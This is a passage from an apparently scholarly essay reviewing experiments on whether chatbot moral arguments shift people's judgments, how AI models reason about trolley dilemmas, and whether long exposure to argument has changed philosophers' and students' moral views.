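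Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argue that the people in such interviews had reasons all along. In the story, the siblings came to no harm, but most participants didn't believe this. They doubted that a brother and sister could have sex and then carry on as if nothing had happened. In earlier work, Royzman and colleagues had found that people condemned the siblings more if they expected more harm, but not if they were more easily disgusted. Railton's comparison with Russian roulette may therefore describe a reason that many people could have given if the interviewer had let them.

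Once an interviewer has insisted that nobody was harmed, bringing up harm again seems slow-witted or rude. Royzman and colleagues found that they could lead participants to show all the usual signs of dumbfounding, including admitting that they had no reasons, even though they still held reasons that the interviewer's objections did not answer. The participants later retracted that admission. When the researchers accounted for what participants believed about harm and about which considerations count as reasons, they estimated that about zero were truly dumbfounded.

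The interviewer's objections also assumed that only harm can make an act wrong. Someone who says "because they're brother and sister" has given a reason, though not one that satisfies a person looking for harm. A chatbot that keeps asking who gets hurt could lead many people to say they have no reason for a view when they do. Researchers who took those answers as a sign that people had changed their minds would overestimate how many had.

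This criticism doesn't apply to the findings on double effect. Nobody argued with Cushman's participants or ruled out their answers, and they still gave an adequate explanation only 32% of the time. Cushman and colleagues also point out that people who condemn the siblings can state the principle they are following, that siblings should not have sex, even if they can't justify it, whereas most people who follow double effect can't state the principle.

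## Does AI-written argument favour some moral views over others?

In most of the experiments on giving reasons, people had to find the reasons themselves. A chatbot supplies reasons and can answer objections for as long as people raise them, so its arguments might change moral judgments that people's own reasons don't. A drift toward easily stated views would also require arguments for those views to change more minds than arguments for views that are hard to state. Researchers have good evidence that AI arguments change moral judgments, but most have compared utilitarian arguments with deontological ones. Both kinds can be short, so this comparison doesn't test whether easily stated views have an advantage.

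### Two chatbots with opposite principles

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from GPT-4o, one set to argue from duties and the other from outcomes. In the first of two experiments, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots, in two or three exchanges, and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 once more without help.

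Lyu and colleagues used process dissociation, a simpler relative of the CNI model, to separate concern for duties from concern for outcomes. Half of the dilemmas describe a harmful act that does more good than harm, and the other half describe a similar act that does more harm than good. In an invented example, an engineer can open a dam, which would drown a farmer but save a town from fire in one version and an empty barn in the other. Someone who cares only about outcomes would open the dam for the town but not for the barn, while someone who cares only about the duty not to kill would refuse in both versions.

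The method assumes that concern for outcomes decides a judgment with probability *U*. If it doesn't, duty leads the person to reject the act with probability *D*. This gives two equations:

- Chance of rejecting an act that does more harm than good = *U* + (1 − *U*)*D*
- Chance of rejecting an act that does more good than harm = (1 − *U*)*D*

Subtracting the second from the first gives *U*, and dividing the second by 1 − *U* gives *D*. For example, if a woman rejects eight of the ten acts that do more harm than good and four of the ten that do more good, her *U* is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and her *D* is 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.67. A man who rejects all 20 acts has a *U* of 0 and a *D* of 1. This makes him a perfect deontologist under process dissociation, though he may just prefer to do nothing. The CNI model is meant to distinguish that preference from deontological judgment.

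These are the average scores in the first experiment. Zero is the average over the whole experiment, and one unit is about one standard deviation.

| Chatbot | Concern for | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued from duties | Duties | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Argued from duties | Outcomes | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Argued from outcomes | Duties | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
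| Argued from outcomes | Outcomes | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot raised concern for its own principle by more than 0.8 and did not reliably change concern for the other. Most of the increase remained two weeks later. These are large changes for one session, and practice at judging dilemmas can't explain them, because the two groups moved in different directions. However, people judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered what they and the chatbot had concluded about a particular case without adopting a principle they would apply to a new one.

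In the two weeks after the conversations, concern for duties fell by 0.23 in the first group, which was statistically significant, and concern for outcomes fell by 0.16 in the second, which was not. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the influence lasts longer for outcomes than for duties, but a significant decline in one group and a non-significant one in the other is weak evidence that the two declines differ. The gap between them is only 0.07, and the published statistics imply a margin of error of about 0.27 on that gap. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time. If the influence did last longer for outcomes, that would matter for the drift, because even a small difference could add up over many conversations.

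### Caution about new policies

The second experiment, with 274 Americans, included a group who judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Compared with this group, people who talked to the duty chatbot showed 0.77 standard deviations more concern for duties, and people who talked to the outcome chatbot showed 0.67 standard deviations more concern for outcomes. The duty chatbot also reduced concern for outcomes by 0.75 standard deviations, while the outcome chatbot hardly affected concern for duties, so if either principle had an advantage in this experiment, it was duty.

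Participants then imagined that their local government was considering 11 new policies, and rated how much they agreed with each and how likely they were to vote for it. Lyu and colleagues estimated how much each chatbot had shifted these ratings through its effect on people's moral inclinations. The duty chatbot lowered people's willingness to vote for all 11 policies and their agreement with ten of them, by roughly 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The outcome chatbot had no reliable effect on the ratings of any policy.

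The 11 policies included free choice on abortion, a ban on private gun ownership, compulsory vaccination and the torture of terrorists. Few moral principles would count against all of these. Lyu and colleagues suggest that thinking about duties makes people wary of taking part in something that might be wrong, and that because every policy was new, people could avoid taking part by leaving things as they were. Process dissociation can't distinguish this caution from concern for duty, so the duty chatbot may have made people more reluctant to act rather than more attached to particular duties. The estimates are also indirect, because they assume that people's answers to the dilemmas reflect something that then changes their views on policy. A general reluctance to approve of things could have lowered approval in both the dilemmas and the policy questions.

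As for the outcome chatbot, Lyu and colleagues point out that people disagree about what a policy would lead to. Someone who comes to care more about the consequences of gun control may support it or oppose it, depending on what she thinks it would do. So many people can come to accept a moral principle without public opinion changing on any particular law.

Neither experiment tests the drift, because both chatbots defended principles that fit in a sentence. "Don't harm innocent people" is about as easy to state as "do what leads to the best outcome". A proper test would compare a chatbot that defends double effect, which few people can explain, with one that defends the difference between harmful acts and harmful omissions, which most people can. If the drift is real, the second chatbot should change more minds. Even if the two effects differed by 0.3 standard deviations, researchers would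 need about 350 people in each of four groups (two with chatbots and two without) to have a good chance of detecting the difference, which is more than Lyu and colleagues had in total.

In the doctoral thesis *What Should (A)I Do?*, Wolff (2026) found a clearer advantage for duty-based (deontological) advice. Participants read advice, with some explanation, on nine dilemmas about sacrificing people. Deontological advice reliably led to more deontological choices, but utilitarian advice had little effect. In another experiment, participants chose before receiving advice. Those who had made a utilitarian choice in a sacrificial dilemma were especially likely to abandon it when the advice opposed it. AI and human advisers had about the same influence throughout.

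Wolff's results may differ from Lyu's because of the format. Wolff's participants read a piece of advice, while Lyu's could raise objections and get answers. People may need that kind of exchange before they accept an argument for sacrificing someone. Both sets of results count against the idea that AI argument naturally turns people into utilitarians.

### Advice with good reasons, absurd reasons and none

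A chatbot that discusses a dilemma gives people both reasons and a verdict, and they may respond mainly to the verdict. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, separated the two. In one of their dilemmas, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. In the main experiment, 663 people in Britain judged either this dilemma or one about a used car. They then asked a chatbot their own questions, and finally read what they believed was its advice on the dilemma, which always favoured the selfish option.

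One group read sensible reasons, for example that the extra $100 would be useful and that the uncle would probably understand. Another group read a bare recommendation, padded with a restatement of the facts. For a third group, the researchers had an AI model write absurd reasons, such as that laptops might become sentient and resent a low price, and that fortune-telling squirrels had predicted that selling for more would make the seller a legend.

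People who read the bare recommendation moved about 7 points towards the selfish option on a 100-point scale. The published averages imply that people who read the sensible reasons moved about 10 points, but the difference could easily be chance. The absurd reasons backfired, moving people about 7 points away from the selfish option. Landes and colleagues had not predicted the backfire, so other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on that result.

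Landes and colleagues think people check whether advice seems good enough and follow it if nothing looks wrong. Trust in the adviser doesn't seem to explain this. In an earlier experiment with 490 people, half first got useless advice from the chatbot, such as suggesting daily interpretive dance for a colleague whose teammates weren't doing their share. They rated the chatbot much lower than the other half did, but its advice on the dilemma influenced them just as much. In another experiment, people who thought a philosopher had written the advice rated the adviser as more reliable than people who thought ChatGPT had, but the advice had about the same influence on both groups.

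*Justification optional* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2026) found much the same in a study of 1,269 people who were given a dilemma about sacrificing someone. Participants did not accept advice more readily when it came with a justification, whether they believed it came from a chatbot or from a human moral adviser. Krügel and colleagues suggest that advice of any kind offers people an easy way out of a dilemma.

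If reasons add so little, a moral view gains little from having more of them. A chatbot that said "I wouldn't push him, though I can't tell you why" might be about as persuasive as one that gave the compact argument for saving five people. The toy model of the drift leaves this out, because in it people only weigh intuitions against stated reasons. If people mostly follow verdicts, which way chatbots move opinion depends on the verdicts they give.

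But people in the laptop experiment already knew the sensible reasons they were given, such as that $100 is worth having and that uncles can be understanding. The drift is supposed to come from arguments that people haven't met before and can't answer. Landes and colleagues also tested reasons only for the selfish option, and people may have been reluctant to find those reasons convincing. The experiment also used four sentences of advice rather than a discussion. Lyu and colleagues didn't include a chatbot that gave only verdicts, so their experiments can't show whether the large changes they found depended on the reasons.

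Content does seem to matter in politics. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues published experiments in *Science* in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with AI models. The models changed more minds when their messages contained many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. This fits with the laptop experiment if reasons persuade mainly by giving people new information. A voter may not know what a housing policy costs, whereas the seller of the laptop already has all the facts.

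This result only partly supports the drift. It suggests that a moral view gains from having a lot of support that can be put into words, especially facts, which would disadvantage a view whose defenders can say only that something feels wrong. But a compact argument contains few facts. The case for pushing the man off the footbridge, for example, needs only the number of deaths, so a chatbot making that case would soon run out of information to add.

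### When the chatbot argues against the user

Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, recruited 56 students and 74 people aged 65 to 83 in Japan to judge the switch and footbridge cases. After giving a verdict, participants read aloud a ChatGPT counterargument that approached the question from five angles. About 32% reversed their verdict on the switch case and 37% on the footbridge case. Older participants changed their ratings more than younger ones on the switch case, but not on the footbridge case. Older people who reversed their footbridge verdict scored lower on most of the cognitive tests than those who didn't.

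The arguments probably had less effect than these percentages suggest. Tamura and colleagues had no comparison group that judged the cases twice without hearing an argument, and some people change their answers anyway. The experimenter also reminded participants of their verdict and then had them read aloud an argument against it, which they may have taken as a hint that they were wrong. Only nine of the 74 older participants had ever used a chatbot.

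Still, the footbridge result is some evidence against the view that intuitions about pushing are nearly immune to argument. Before the counterargument, 35 of the 130 participants approved of pushing the man. Afterwards, 48 people reversed their verdict, so at least 13 must have switched from condemning the push to approving of it. The researchers had expected arguments to work better in the switch case, where feelings are weaker, but found no reliable difference.

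However, a rise in approval of pushing would not be enough to show the drift, because it could happen even if the counterarguments were equally effective in both directions. If 37% of each side changed their minds, about 35 of the 95 people who condemned the push would then approve of it, and about 13 of the 35 who approved would condemn it. Approval would rise from 27% to 44%. In the switch case, a 32% reversal rate on both sides would lower approval from 65% to 55%. If everyone hears an equally effective case against their own view, opinion moves towards an even split, so the less popular view gains support. To find the drift, researchers would need to show that a larger *share* of people leave the hard-to-state view than leave its rival.

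### The reasons that AI models give

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave dozens of AI models 640 dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car will kill one of two groups, such as a doctor or a criminal, or one girl or five elderly women, and the model has to choose which to save. A separate AI model sorted the reasons given into 16 types, half of which the researchers labelled consequentialist, such as saving the most lives, and half deontological, such as treating everyone equally. On a sample, its sorting agreed fairly well with that of human readers.

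They then scored the answers on a scale from −1, where every reason is deontological, to 1, where every reason is consequentialist. Reasons that the sorting model ranked as more relevant counted for more. When models reasoned first and then chose, the average score was 0.052, close to an even balance. When they chose first and explained afterwards, it was 0.230. If every reason were one kind or the other, the consequentialist share would have risen from about 53% to about 62%.

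The order of reasoning and decision may matter for ordinary users, because someone who gets a verdict from a chatbot and then asks why gets an explanation made after the decision. But the subject of the dilemma mattered more than the order. When models reasoned first, the average was 0.364 for dilemmas about age, where they tended to mention how many years each person had left, and −0.143 for dilemmas about gender, where they tended to mention fairness. The models seem to give the reasons people usually give on a topic, rather than prefer one moral theory.

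Models that reasoned first gave less consequentialist explanations but made more consequentialist choices. When one group was larger, they saved it 79% of the time, compared with 64% for models that chose first. This may be partly because of how Samway and colleagues labelled the reasons. They counted "everyone's life has equal value" as deontological, but utilitarians believe it too, and it is a good reason to save five people over one. In their data, models that gave this reason more often also saved the larger group more often. The difference between 0.052 and 0.230 may therefore reflect the style of the explanations more than the moral theory behind them.

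*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) describes another mismatch between models' stated reasons and their choices. It uses a scale of moral development that runs from avoiding punishment to acting on universal principles. Some models made choices typical of the lower stages but justified them in the language of the highest. The paper suggests this happens because training teaches models how mature moral reasoning sounds, an explanation it calls moral ventriloquism. If so, even careful readers of the reasons may learn little about how a model reached its verdict.

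Samway and colleagues also compared six reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, with similar models without this training. In five of the six pairs, the reasoning model gave more consequentialist reasons. The average increase across all six pairs was about 0.16, which is only just statistically significant with so few pairs. All six reasoning models saved the larger group more often than their counterparts.

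### Training on people's preferences

Samway and colleagues also have some evidence on how training on human approval affects moral reasoning. They compared one model with 12 versions of it, each trained further on a different collection of preferred and rejected answers. The original scored 0.17, and 11 of the 12 versions scored higher. The highest-scoring version, at 0.41, had been further trained on the votes of ordinary users who compared chatbots' answers side by side.

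Preferences about mathematical solutions and about answers on programming forums also raised the score, so approval of moral arguments can't fully explain this apparent shift towards consequentialist reasons. Samway and colleagues tested four other models, and three became more deontological after similar training. They conclude that the effect depends on the model and the data. The training more consistently increased how often models chose to save the larger group, though usually by only a few percentage points.

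### What chatbots say about the footbridge

A tendency to approve of pushing the man off the footbridge would be a more direct sign that AI favours easily stated views. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) asked two OpenAI models about the trolley cases 1,000 times each. GPT-4o never said that the user should push the man, while o1-mini, a reasoning model, said so 40% of the time. In the switch case, GPT-4o said yes 41.5% of the time and o1-mini 99.2%. Pfeffer and colleagues wonder whether models that are better at logic are more utilitarian because personal rights are "harder to operationalize". If so, the shift towards easily stated views would be happening within the models themselves.

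*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated the study with four models and several wordings, and the difference on the switch disappeared. GPT-4o answered yes to "Should I pull the lever?" only 14% of the time, mostly because it refused to answer or gave no clear answer. When asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, it answered yes 99% of the time. The other three models also answered yes almost every time.

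The footbridge results are less tidy. These are the shares of answers that approved of pushing:

| Model | Reasoning model? | "Should I push?", case named only | "Should I push?", case described | "Is it morally permissible?", case named only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 7% | 0% | 92% |
| o3-mini | Yes | 2% | 71% | 53% |
| o3 | Yes | 5% | 43% | 9% |

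When Himmelreich described the case, both reasoning models often approved of pushing and the other two never did. This is the best evidence in these studies that reasoning leads AI to favour the compact argument. But both reasoning models approved far less often when Himmelreich asked the same question but only named the case, partly because they then refused to answer more than half the time. When the question was whether pushing was permissible, again with the case only named, o3-mini's approval rose from 2% to 53% but o3's rose only from 5% to 9%. A settled moral view would not depend so much on how the question is put. GPT-4o-mini's 92% probably means little, because in the switch case it kept answering "yes" even when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no".

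The average approval rate for pushing in Awad and colleagues' data was 51%, so 43% would not make o3 more utilitarian than the public. Uniformity is the greater worry. People who ask their friends about the footbridge will hear both answers, but if millions of people consult a model that nearly always gives the same answer, as all four models did on the switch, the less popular answer may become harder to find.

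Small changes in wording can have large effects in other dilemmas too. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers. Himmelreich got different results even with identical wording. On one day, 30% of GPT-4o's answers approved of turning the trolley, and nine days later 14% did, perhaps because OpenAI had changed the safety filters around the model.

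*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests of AI models, describes the models' moral outlook as generally rationalist, consequentialist and averse to harm, but cautions that the results don't show stable moral beliefs. In one of the studies it covers, models adjusted their moral justifications to suit the political identity mentioned in the prompt. A chatbot that does this with its users would help both conservatives and liberals put their own moral intuitions into words, which would work against a drift towards any one moral view.

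The models that Samway and Himmelreich tested date from spring 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released several generations of more capable ones. If reasoning makes models approve of pushing, newer models might approve more often. They might also be better at identifying what the compact argument leaves out. The older results don't reliably show which has happened.

### Cost-benefit language and polished prose

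People may dislike consequentialist reasons, even if AI models lean towards them. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), which has a co-author at Google DeepMind, collected verdicts and short justifications for 60 scenarios from people and from two older OpenAI models. Other participants guessed whether a person or an AI had written each answer, and said whether they agreed with it. They tended to disagree with answers that contained words such as "lives", "save" and "deaths", and to agree with answers that contained "murder", as in the claim that murdering innocent people is always wrong.

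This suggests that the wording of the compact argument for pushing can put people off. But the words "lives" and "deaths" come up most in scenarios like the footbridge case, or the case of a doctor who could sacrifice one patient to save five. Most people reject the sacrifice in these scenarios anyway, so participants may have disagreed with the verdict without minding the reasoning. And "murdering innocent people is always wrong" is as compact as any utilitarian slogan, so if people do prefer it, they are choosing between two easily stated views.

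Participants also agreed more with the AI's answers than with other people's in the most troubling scenarios, such as the footbridge, although they agreed less with any answer they believed an AI had written. Garcia and colleagues suggest that the AI's answers may have seemed better reasoned. A simpler possibility is that the AI gave the more popular verdict more often. The preference was reliable only for the newer of the two models, which approved of sacrificing people in these scenarios less often than the human writers did, and the measure of agreement included agreement with the verdict.

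Style could be part of the explanation too. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni and colleagues had people compare ten pairs of answers about why an act was wrong or acceptable. Each pair had one answer by a university student and one by GPT-4. People rated the AI's answers as more virtuous, trustworthy and intelligent. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes these ratings to the way the answers were written. Garcia and colleagues found similar evidence. When they had an AI model shorten the older model's answers and add typing errors, participants showed no preference for those answers over people's in the troubling scenarios, though the preference for that model's answers had been weak to begin with.

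If people treat good prose as a sign of good moral judgment, AI could help hard-to-state views as much as easily stated ones. A nurse who thinks a hospital's plan is wrong can now get her misgivings written up as smoothly as the managers' case for it. But a chatbot can polish only what she can put into words, and a reader impressed by the prose may not notice that her most important concern is missing.

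## What long exposure to argument has done to philosophers and their students

Most experiments on moral argument last no more than an hour, and few follow people for more than a few weeks. Moral philosophers, by contrast, encounter skilful arguments for every side throughout their careers. If abundant argument moves opinion towards views that are easy to put into words, it should have moved philosophers first. Their views therefore offer a test that no laboratory could run, though only a rough one, because philosophers are an unusual group.

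### What philosophers believe

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports on a survey that 1,785 academic philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, completed in autumn 2020. Respondents could accept or lean towards more than one moral theory. About 31% favoured consequentialism, 32% deontology and 37% virtue ethics, the family of views that start from good character and what a kind or honest person would do.

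Decades of argument have not driven moral views that are hard to reduce to rules out of the profession. Virtue ethics, probably the hardest of the three theories to reduce to rules, came out slightly ahead. On another question, a third of those who answered leaned towards particularism, which is roughly the view that morality does not depend on general principles.

Philosophers have also kept the distinction between the trolley cases. 63% said that one ought to turn the trolley and 13% that one ought not to, while 22% said that one ought to push the man and 56% that one ought not to. If we leave out other answers, 83% would turn the trolley and 28% would push. The averages among Awad and colleagues' volunteers were 81% and 51%, so philosophers agree with them about turning the trolley but seem much less willing to push, though more willing than the people Hauser and colleagues tested. Nearly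 every philosopher knows the compact argument for pushing, and most of them reject its conclusion. Even some who favour the theory behind it reject that conclusion, since 532 respondents favoured consequentialism but only 382 of all respondents would push.

The order of the questions also affected the answers. Among philosophers who said not to push, 33% of those who saw the footbridge case first also said not to turn the trolley, compared with about 16% of those who saw it second. People who wanted their answers to be consistent seem to have changed the verdict that is easy to defend, turning the trolley, to fit the one that is hard to explain, not pushing. Bourget and Chalmers found that the switch case had only a weak effect on answers about the footbridge.

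### How philosophers' views moved

Bourget and Chalmers had asked 931 philosophers many of the same questions in 2009, for *What do philosophers believe?* (2013). To measure change, they compared similar departments in both years and looked at the people who answered both times. The table counts only people who chose a single answer, so its figures for the moral theories are lower than those above. It leaves out the footbridge question because the 2009 survey did not include it.

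| Answer | Similar departments, 2009 | Similar departments, 2020 | Same people, 2009 | Same people, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | 23.6% | 21.3% | 29.4% | 23.7% |
| Deontology | 25.9% | 22.5% | 22.8% | 20.8% |
| Virtue ethics | 18.2% | 18.2% | 16.0% | 18.7% |
| Turn the trolley | 68.2% | 66.2% | 74.8% | 67.4% |
| Don't turn the trolley | 7.6% | 11.9% | 6.2% | 10.7% |

Part of the fall in the first two rows occurred because the 2020 form made it easier to choose several theories at once. Bourget and Chalmers correct for this by comparing each answer's change with the average change for that question. After the correction, consequentialism still lost 4.0 points among the people who answered twice, and virtue ethics gained 4.4. The largest corrected change on any question in this group was 5.9 points towards leaving the trolley alone. Thomson had published her case for that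 answer in 2008 and may have persuaded some respondents, though the survey didn't collect reasons.

These changes are small. The published percentages imply that about 340 people answered both times, so consequentialism lost around 19 of them. But the simplest version of the drift, in which argument slowly turns people into consequentialists, predicts that consequentialism would have gained people.

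### Why philosophers may be protected

The spread of opinion among philosophers could mean that the drift is weak, or that philosophers have a defence against it that other people lack. Their usual method, reflective equilibrium, lets a judgement about a particular case count against a principle. About half the respondents rated intuition-based philosophy among the most useful or important methods, while 29% rejected it. Specialists in normative ethics favoured it somewhat more than their colleagues did.

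Philosophers disagree about how much weight judgments about cases deserve. Lerner et al. (2013) argue against favouring general principles over judgments about cases by default when the two conflict. They point out that people often endorse false generalisations, such as "All ducks lay eggs", although male ducks lay none. Someone who agrees that we should always save the greater number may similarly be endorsing something that is only usually true.

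In the toy model, this professional habit keeps *w*, the weight given to stated reasons, fairly low. So the surveys show that people can live with abundant argument for decades without giving up views that are hard to state, but not that people without the habit will do the same. Someone who asks a chatbot about the footbridge case may never have heard that they are allowed to keep their verdict and reject a premise.

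Academic careers probably help as well, because philosophy, unlike most other communities, rewards some of its members for putting hard-to-state views into words. A philosopher can build a reputation by finding a new defence of an unpopular view.

Philosophers may also have changed their views a lot on eating meat, where the argument conflicts less with intuition. In Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 survey, 45% of philosophers thought it wrong to eat meat in ordinary circumstances, including 18% who also objected to other animal products. Younger philosophers were more likely to hold the stricter view, and no other answer they listed was as closely related to age. The usual argument is short: farming causes animals great suffering, and enjoying the taste doesn't justify it. But veganism has also spread among young people who have never taken a philosophy class, so the survey can't show how much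 the argument contributed.

### A community that argues and is mostly consequentialist

Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. They argue a great deal, often in long posts on public forums, and their moral views are far less varied than philosophers'. In the movement's 2019 survey, run by the research group Rethink Priorities, about four in five respondents identified with consequentialism, most of them with utilitarianism.

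The movement recruits people by asking them to compare outcomes, which attracts consequentialists. That could explain why it has so many of them, though someone who expects the drift could instead say that this happens when people argue without giving intuitions an official role. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of the people who hear about the movement are consequentialists, and that they are 16 times as likely to join as everyone else. Then four consequentialists join for every non-consequentialist, and the movement is 80% consequentialist before anyone in it has heard an argument. Sixteen is a large ratio, but the movement is tiny and most people who hear of it never join.

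Philosophers are also self-selected. Bourget and Chalmers found that 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion believed in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers. It seems more likely that many chose the subject because they already believed than that their research persuaded them, though it may have persuaded some. Similarly, people who enjoy testing principles against odd cases may be more likely to become moral philosophers, and people who find such cases silly may leave after one course.

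Following the same people over time removes some of this problem, so the right-hand columns of the table are the most useful. But the philosophers in those columns already had jobs in 2009, so if argument changes people mostly in their first years of study, it had already changed them. Researchers need to recruit people who haven't yet encountered the arguments, then choose which ones they encounter.

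### Teaching students about meat

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, studied four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. In one week, about half the discussion groups covered the ethics of eating meat and the rest covered giving to charity. Students in the meat groups read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels, "The Basic Argument for Vegetarianism", and discussed it for 50 minutes. They could also watch an 11-minute film with footage from factory farms. The assignment was not perfectly random, but students did not know about the experiment when they chose their groups.

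The researchers disagreed about whether the students would buy less meat. Cokelet and Singer thought they would. Schwitzgebel expected only their opinions to change, because he had found that philosophy professors are more likely than other professors to condemn eating meat but report eating it about as often.

About a week later, 43% of the students in the meat groups agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% in the charity groups. On the full seven-point scale, the difference was 0.35 standard deviations. The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Before the discussions, 52% of purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat in both groups. Afterwards, contrary to what Schwitzgebel had expected, the figure fell to 45% in the meat groups, while it stayed at 52% in the charity groups. The odds that a purchase contained meat fell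 by about a fifth in the meat groups.

A second measure showed no difference between the groups. Students received a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, and in each group 10% of those who used it bought a meal without meat. Only a third of the students used the voucher, though, so the researchers could have missed a difference of five or six percentage points.

The charity groups read an article by Singer, which argues that it is wrong to spend hundreds of dollars on luxuries when the money could save a child's life. His argument is at least as compact as Rachels's, but it did not have the effect he wanted. Afterwards the charity groups were less inclined than the meat groups to say they would avoid spending large amounts on luxuries. They may have resented the criticism, or realised how much they would have to give up if restaurant meals counted as luxuries.

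### What part of the teaching worked

The first study's result might have been due to the film, or to the teaching assistants, since all those who taught the meat groups were vegetarians. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) therefore had 730 students read and discuss Rachels, showed the film to only about half of them, and included teaching assistants who ate meat.

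The share of students who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% at the start of term to 54% after the class, and the film made no detectable difference. At the end of the discussion, 36% of students who had seen the film and 41% of those who had not pledged anonymously to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Opinions also shifted among students whose teaching assistants had said they were not vegetarians themselves. Meat fell from 51% to 42% of the larger purchases among students who took the classes and stayed constant among those who did not. The fall may have been bigger among those who saw the film, but the researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students in the classes, too few to be sure.

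So people don't need to see suffering animals to change their minds about eating them. This is some of the best evidence that a written argument, with a chance to discuss it, can change moral opinion and behaviour outside a laboratory. It is less clear that the reasoning caused the change. The share who pledged ranged from 5% in one discussion group to 79% in another, although everyone had read the same article. In one group, a student stood up and announced they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others. A person alone with a chatbot would get the argument without the influence of classmates.

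The studies also don't show the drift. Students read an article on only one side, though their teaching assistants raised objections. Nobody assigned a defence of eating meat, let alone one based on tradition or on what a shared meal means to a family. The researchers chose the topic partly because most philosophers who write about it think people should eat less factory-farmed meat. The argument may therefore have moved students because it was good, and a worse one of the same length might not have.

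The studies also don't show that the change lasts. In the first one, the researchers estimated that students bought less meat for at least several weeks. They also describe an experiment by Jalil and colleagues, who taught economics students about meat's effects on health and the climate. The share of those students' meals that contained meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then slowly returned to roughly its earlier level by the end of the academic year.

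Professors seem to show the same gap between opinion and behaviour. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011) compared 198 ethicists with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects, on matters such as vegetarianism, giving blood and keeping in touch with one's mother. The ethicists held themselves to somewhat stricter standards on some of these, but across this and other studies, Schwitzgebel and Rust found that ethicists behaved no better than comparable professors. Long exposure to argument may change what people say is right without much changing how they live.

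### An argument worth a dollar

Schwitzgebel had other reasons to doubt the power of argument. He and two colleagues had found that moving stories about rescued children made people give more to charity, but their philosophical arguments had repeatedly failed to do so, as he recalls in *Contest Winner! A Philosophical Argument That Effectively Convinces Research Participants to Donate* (2020). He and Cushman therefore offered a $1,000 prize for an argument that worked. The rules excluded stories, pictures, vivid descriptions and real people.

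They received 90 entries, most of them from philosophers, psychologists and behavioural economists. In the winning entry, Lindauer and Singer explain that $25 can save a child in a poor country from going blind with trachoma, an eye infection, and ask readers how much they would give to save their own child's sight. *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving* reports a test of five of the most promising entries on 2,161 people, who could give away some of a possible $10 bonus. Those who read an argument gave about $1 more on average than those who read a neutral text. The winner did best, but two others came close enough that its lead could be due to chance.

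The researchers then tested all 90 arguments on about 9,000 people to find out what the effective ones had in common. Arguments did better if they mentioned children, said exactly what a donation would achieve, or stressed that a small sacrifice would do a lot of good. Saying that all people matter equally helped much less, although the logic of an argument for helping strangers depends mostly on that premise. *What Types of Argument Convince People to Donate to Charity?* (Schwitzgebel, 2024) had ranked the equality premise first in a simpler analysis, but only four of the arguments used it.

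Careful qualification did not increase donations either. In the simpler analysis, people who read arguments that answered objections gave $3.29 on average, while the others gave $3.45. The difference is small and may not be real, but if it is, it would matter for views that can be defended only with several qualifications.

Yet the most successful of the 90 arguments runs to several paragraphs and includes a warning that it is "a bit long". People who read it gave an average of $4.88, nearly $1.50 more than people who read the others. Some of that difference is luck. With about 100 readers for each argument, the best of 90 equally good arguments would probably have come out about 75 cents above average. The argument relies on the reader's intuition that one should save a child drowning in a shallow pond. It then explains away people's weaker concern for distant children by suggesting that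 it comes from humans having evolved in small groups.

The most persuasive of 90 arguments for a good cause owed some of its appeal to the misleading claim that a $5 mosquito net can save a life. A single net can, but most don't, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that saving a life this way costs thousands of dollars on average.

### A single case against a principle

Lindauer and Singer used a case that readers feel strongly about to support a general conclusion, but such a case can also turn people against one. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, asked people how far they agreed that in matters of life and death one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". Most people agree strongly with this when they see it on its own. Before rating it, some participants judged the surgeon case, while the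 others judged a story that had nothing to do with morality.

Participants who had just considered the surgeon agreed with the principle 0.79 standard deviations less. When they returned about six hours later and rated it again, the difference was still 0.59. The researchers had not told them that the case was a problem for the principle, and had mixed both in with unrelated stories and statements.

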